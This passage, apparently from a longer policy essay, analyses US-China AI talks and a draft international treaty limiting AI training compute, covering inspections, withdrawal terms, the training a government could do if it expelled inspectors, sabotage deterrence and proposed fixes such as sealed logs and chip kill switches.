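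The channel is meant for emergencies. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A direct line might help, but its usefulness would depend on details such as what counts as an "incident" and who answers the call. Each side would also have to take the other's explanation on trust, because neither country's inspectors can visit the other's data centres. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

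On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for exchanges on testing models before release and preserving human control, and for a direct channel to report serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was already working. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the two countries would cooperate more on AI. The two leaders also agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), but neither side had explained how this would work.

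Either government could close such a channel and lose little immediately. Suppose each would lose 10 arbitrary units if it could not reach the other during a serious AI incident, and the chance of such an incident is 5 percent a year. Closing the channel for a year would then lose each side 0.5 units on average. A government might accept so small a loss to make a public protest, but the other side would also have little reason to make a concession to keep the channel open.

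In July 2024, China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The first round had taken place only in November 2023. China suspended the talks without first setting a deadline. It said it was willing to keep communicating if the United States respected its core interests, but Washington went on selling arms to Taiwan. The talks had never involved inspections, but the two governments lost an opportunity to discuss their nuclear forces because of a separate dispute.

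The AI dialogue could end the same way, over Taiwan or computer chips. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Their trade truce runs only until January 2027. Yet at the summit Xi promised more cooperation on AI, probably because he hoped good relations with Trump would prevent further restrictions.

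## A future AI treaty: how the threat would change

No treaty with AI inspections was known to be in force in late 2026, but researchers had been drafting such treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early example, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

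A much more detailed draft came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers argue that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

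### What inspectors would check

Companies train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of power. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A register would list each cluster's location, the number and type of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and ask for approval two weeks before moving any chips.

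A chip count does not show what the chips are doing, so the draft also regulates training runs. It bans new runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the treaty's technical body would have supervised access to the code and data. Inspectors could also use cameras and measure the site's power use, heat and network traffic.

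*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the company train and run its models the way it claims? Do those models comply with the rules? Did the company use its declared data centres for anything else? Are there any hidden data centres?

One proposed method resembles nuclear accounting. Inspectors repeat part of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust and check whether the result matches. They then use power meter readings to estimate how much computing the data centre did in total. If the total is much higher than the company declared, the company may have done a training run it did not report.

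Baker and colleagues find six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and could start fairly soon. The technical ones still have unsolved problems, and a determined government could probably get around them today.

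*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that more physical access for inspectors can often compensate until the technology is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as feasible now, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An early AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on inspectors' physical access, which a government can end overnight.

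### Leaving the treaty, or staying in and refusing

The MIRI draft lets a country withdraw over "extraordinary events", as the NPT does, but requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year, the country would have to give up its declared chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military action if it worked toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties during the notice period go beyond the precedents they found.

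Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free to respond by the time it was finished. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI.

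Finke's proposal guards against members being trapped in the treaty while an outsider catches up, whereas the proposal by Scher and colleagues guards against a member building up its chips inside the treaty and then leaving to race ahead.

A government could also stay in the treaty and refuse inspections. The MIRI draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspected sites and gives the host country 24 hours to grant access. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself without breaking the treaty. A host country could also reject the members of the inspection team.

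The rules for declared data centres are stricter. If the technical body cannot verify what a cluster is doing, the country must switch the cluster off and let others check that it stays off. A government that shut out the inspectors and kept its chips running would soon be in open breach. However, the United States and China could veto the technical body's decisions.

### What ninety days without inspectors would allow

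Suppose a government expels inspectors from a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the data centre could perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The gap would therefore allow about one and a half times as much training as GPT-4 received, and about ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues considered close to the state of the art in August 2025.

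| Amount of training | Operations | Time on the 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: inspectors must approve the run | 10²² | 42 minutes |
| MIRI draft: limit on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 7 hours |
| MIRI draft: limit on training new models | 10²⁴ | 3 days |
| EU AI Act: the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| Outside estimate for GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 58 days |

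A company whose model exceeds the EU threshold has extra duties, such as testing the model and reducing its risks, but the model is not banned.

These times assume that the chips are already installed and connected, that the code and data are ready, and that nothing serious goes wrong during the run. A government that still had to build the data centre would need months more. But 10,000 chips is a small number for a leading developer. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most advanced projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands. With 100,000 chips, a government could do the same training in nine days.

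The number of operations is also a poor measure of danger. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. In 2026, when companies may train models as large as they like, another model on the scale of GPT-4 would worry few governments. Such a model would matter much more if a treaty had kept everyone else below 10²⁴ operations for years, because the government that expelled the inspectors could train at about thirty times the limit.

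### How the bargaining would change

No AI treaty exists to test the earlier model, so its implications here are inferences. The clearest change is in *L*, the counterpart's loss if monitoring lapses. In the earlier example, the counterpart lost only 1 in the first month of a lapse, against 3 for conceding. If chips are ready to start a banned run on the day the inspectors leave, it might lose 4 in the first month. It would then do better to concede before the deadline if it thought the threat was more than 75 percent likely to be real.

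Some of that loss would be permanent. A trained model is a computer file, so a government could copy it and hide the copies before the inspectors returned. A government can also hide uranium, but cannot duplicate it.

Hidden chips may be easier to find than hidden uranium if there are enough of them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, while 100 would need more than nine months. Chips also last only a few years, so a hidden stock loses value, unlike uranium.

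Inspectors who returned after a gap could check the chips against the register, much as CFE inspectors could recount tanks. If every chip was still there, they would know that nobody had moved any to a secret site, but they wouldn't know what the chips had computed during the gap.

Commercial secrets would give even an innocent government a stronger reason to want the inspectors gone. Inspectors who check a training run may see the algorithms and the finished model, which are among a company's most valuable property. This raises *b*, the gain from getting rid of inspectors, so the threat becomes more believable but is weaker evidence of cheating. In the earlier Bayes example, a threat raised the counterpart's suspicion from 20 to 50 percent. If secrecy made innocent governments threaten 60 percent of the time instead of 20, suspicion would rise only to 25 percent.

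Better technology could reverse this. Baker and colleagues describe ways to run an agreed test on a model so that inspectors learn only whether it passed. If that worked reliably, a government could no longer cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse, and a refusal would look more suspicious. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted the idea with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break the existing versions.

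Private companies own most of the data centres that inspectors would want to enter. A company could turn inspectors away against its government's wishes, or a government could order it to do so and deny responsibility. As one option, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the host government to report violations on its territory, since it should notice them before foreign inspectors do. If it failed to report one, others could treat it as complicit.

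Companies would also be an important audience for a threat. Companies afraid of leaks might punish a government for backing down, which raises *a*, but those that depend on foreign chips or customers would press it to keep the inspectors. The government would also need some of the companies' staff for a banned run. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and their draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, so a secret run could leak even after the inspectors had left.

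The United States and China would inspect each other, so if one stopped cooperating, the other could stop too and train whatever it liked. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. An American government that valued this lead might think it had less to lose from an open race, so *L* would be smaller for a Chinese threat. China would also lose more by carrying out the threat, which means a higher *c*. The United States would be in a better position to make such a threat. But if unrestricted training is as dangerous as supporters of a treaty believe, a seven-month lead would protect neither country.

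The size of the demand would still matter a great deal. In the arms control cases, a small demand seemed almost necessary for success. An AI treaty would also allow modest demands, such as replacing an inspector or exempting a medical model from the limits. But a government that demanded a higher training limit for itself would be asking to do under inspection much of what others feared it would do in secret. The harm from conceding, *D*, would then be almost as large as *L*. If *L* is 5 and *D* is 4, the counterpart should refuse unless it is more than 80 percent sure that the threat is real.

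### The threat of sabotage

A country that stopped inspections might also have to fear an attack on its data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers may soon deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, for example with cyberattacks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They write that they are not calling for attacks but describing a situation that may arise between states, and that this situation could prevent escalation if governments manage it carefully.

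The MIRI draft would write something similar into a treaty. Given credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb them. Except in emergencies, members would have to try sanctions and other measures first, and an attack would have to end once the danger was over.

Such a threat raises *c*, the loss from ending inspections. The earlier government with *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 4 would carry out its threat to end them. If expelling the inspectors also brought a 30 percent chance of losing 10 to sabotage, *c* would rise to 7 and the government would no longer carry out its threat. Fear of an American attack may have had this effect on North Korea, which let the inspectors stay in June 1994.

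But this works only if the government is safer with inspectors than without them. If it faces the same 30 percent risk either way, expelling them adds nothing to *c*. It may even gain from expelling them, because inspectors know where the targets are. Iran has made this argument since 2025, and it would have some force under an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues list as one advantage of gathering chips in declared facilities that the chips are easier to disable. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

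Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace for long. They argue that the arrangement is stable only while rivals can clearly see and damage each other's projects. Security at those projects would have to stop terrorists and thieves but not foreign spies. These conditions may hold while training takes many thousands of chips in one place, but that could change. Barnett and Scher also worked on the MIRI draft, which keeps sabotage as a last resort but adds inspectors, who would give rivals a clearer view of each other's projects.

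Their objection is especially serious for deadline threats. When the inspectors leave, the rival can see less of the project just as it becomes more worried. If it expects to lose track of the chips after the announced date, it has a reason to attack before then. A government that sets a date to strengthen its bargaining position might therefore provoke an attack.

### Making the threat less useful

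A longer notice period is the simplest remedy to write into a treaty. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, so inspectors would keep their access for a year after a government announced it was leaving. Negotiators could also copy a rule from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. If a country is at war when its notice period ends, it stays bound by that treaty until the war is over. Such a rule would delay withdrawal when it might be most tempting.

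Finke's reasoning suggests an objection to long notice periods. A country that is seven months ahead of its rival but has to wait twelve to leave the treaty might be behind by the time it gets out. The government could also spend the year hiring researchers and writing code for the day the limits end. Finke has a similar worry about treaties with a fixed expiry date. More seriously, no clause can force a government to honour the notice period. If leaving means surrendering its chips, it may prefer to stay in the treaty and shut out the inspectors, as Iran did. Harsher terms for leaving make this option more attractive.

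Sealed logs could reduce the damage from a gap in inspections. The treaty could require data centres to keep recording what their chips do after inspectors lose access, and inspectors could keep a digital fingerprint of each log abroad so they could later check whether anyone had changed the log. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from running a large model would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of running it.

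But a log cannot stop a banned run, and the government that holds it can threaten to destroy it, as Iran did with its stored recordings. Keeping an encrypted copy abroad would remove that threat, but governments may refuse to export logs that might include medical records or intelligence files. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some data for only a few days to limit the risk of leaks, but inspectors returning after 90 days would need it kept much longer. A reliable log also requires chips or sensors that the host cannot fool, and these do not exist yet.

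If a treaty fixed penalties in advance, the other members would not have to argue about how to respond after the inspectors had gone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that a missed report trigger closer scrutiny, similar to the IAEA's special inspections. This might work against a careless company, but a government that had decided to stop reporting would probably refuse the closer inspection too, as North Korea did in 1993. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusal a violation and let others presume that the country is hiding something worse. Penalizing refusal is reasonable, but the presumption is more dangerous because the same reasoning misled governments about Iraq. It would also make a country protecting trade secrets look just as guilty as one training a banned model.

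The Executive Council would also have to approve any penalty, and under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could block any Council action, including action against itself. Negotiators could follow the snapback model and make the penalty take effect after 30 days unless the Council agreed to waive it. But the accused country's rival could then veto the waiver even if the refusal had been a misunderstanding, and neither Washington nor Beijing would easily sign a treaty that gave the other this power.

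Some monitoring doesn't need the monitored country's consent. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish methods that a government can use anywhere, such as satellites, from those that require access. Other members could also track chip sales, since a few companies make most of the advanced chips and the machines that produce them, though China is developing its own supply. This monitoring would continue after the inspectors left, so it reduces *L*. It can reveal a new data centre but is much worse at showing whether the computers inside are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement and call the effectiveness of intelligence work unclear.

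Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option that would need the inspected country's consent only once. Chips could carry a switch that lets the other side shut them down permanently, or a licence that several countries must keep renewing. A government that expelled the inspectors might then lose the use of its data centres within days, so *c* would be very large and very few threats would be believable.

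Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure controls on chips would take two to five years to develop, although less secure versions might be ready within months. A rival could also use a working switch as a weapon during a trade war, or hackers could find a way to trigger it. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through such tools. This would make abuse harder, but it would also give a government that had expelled the inspectors a chance to find an ally who would refuse approval.
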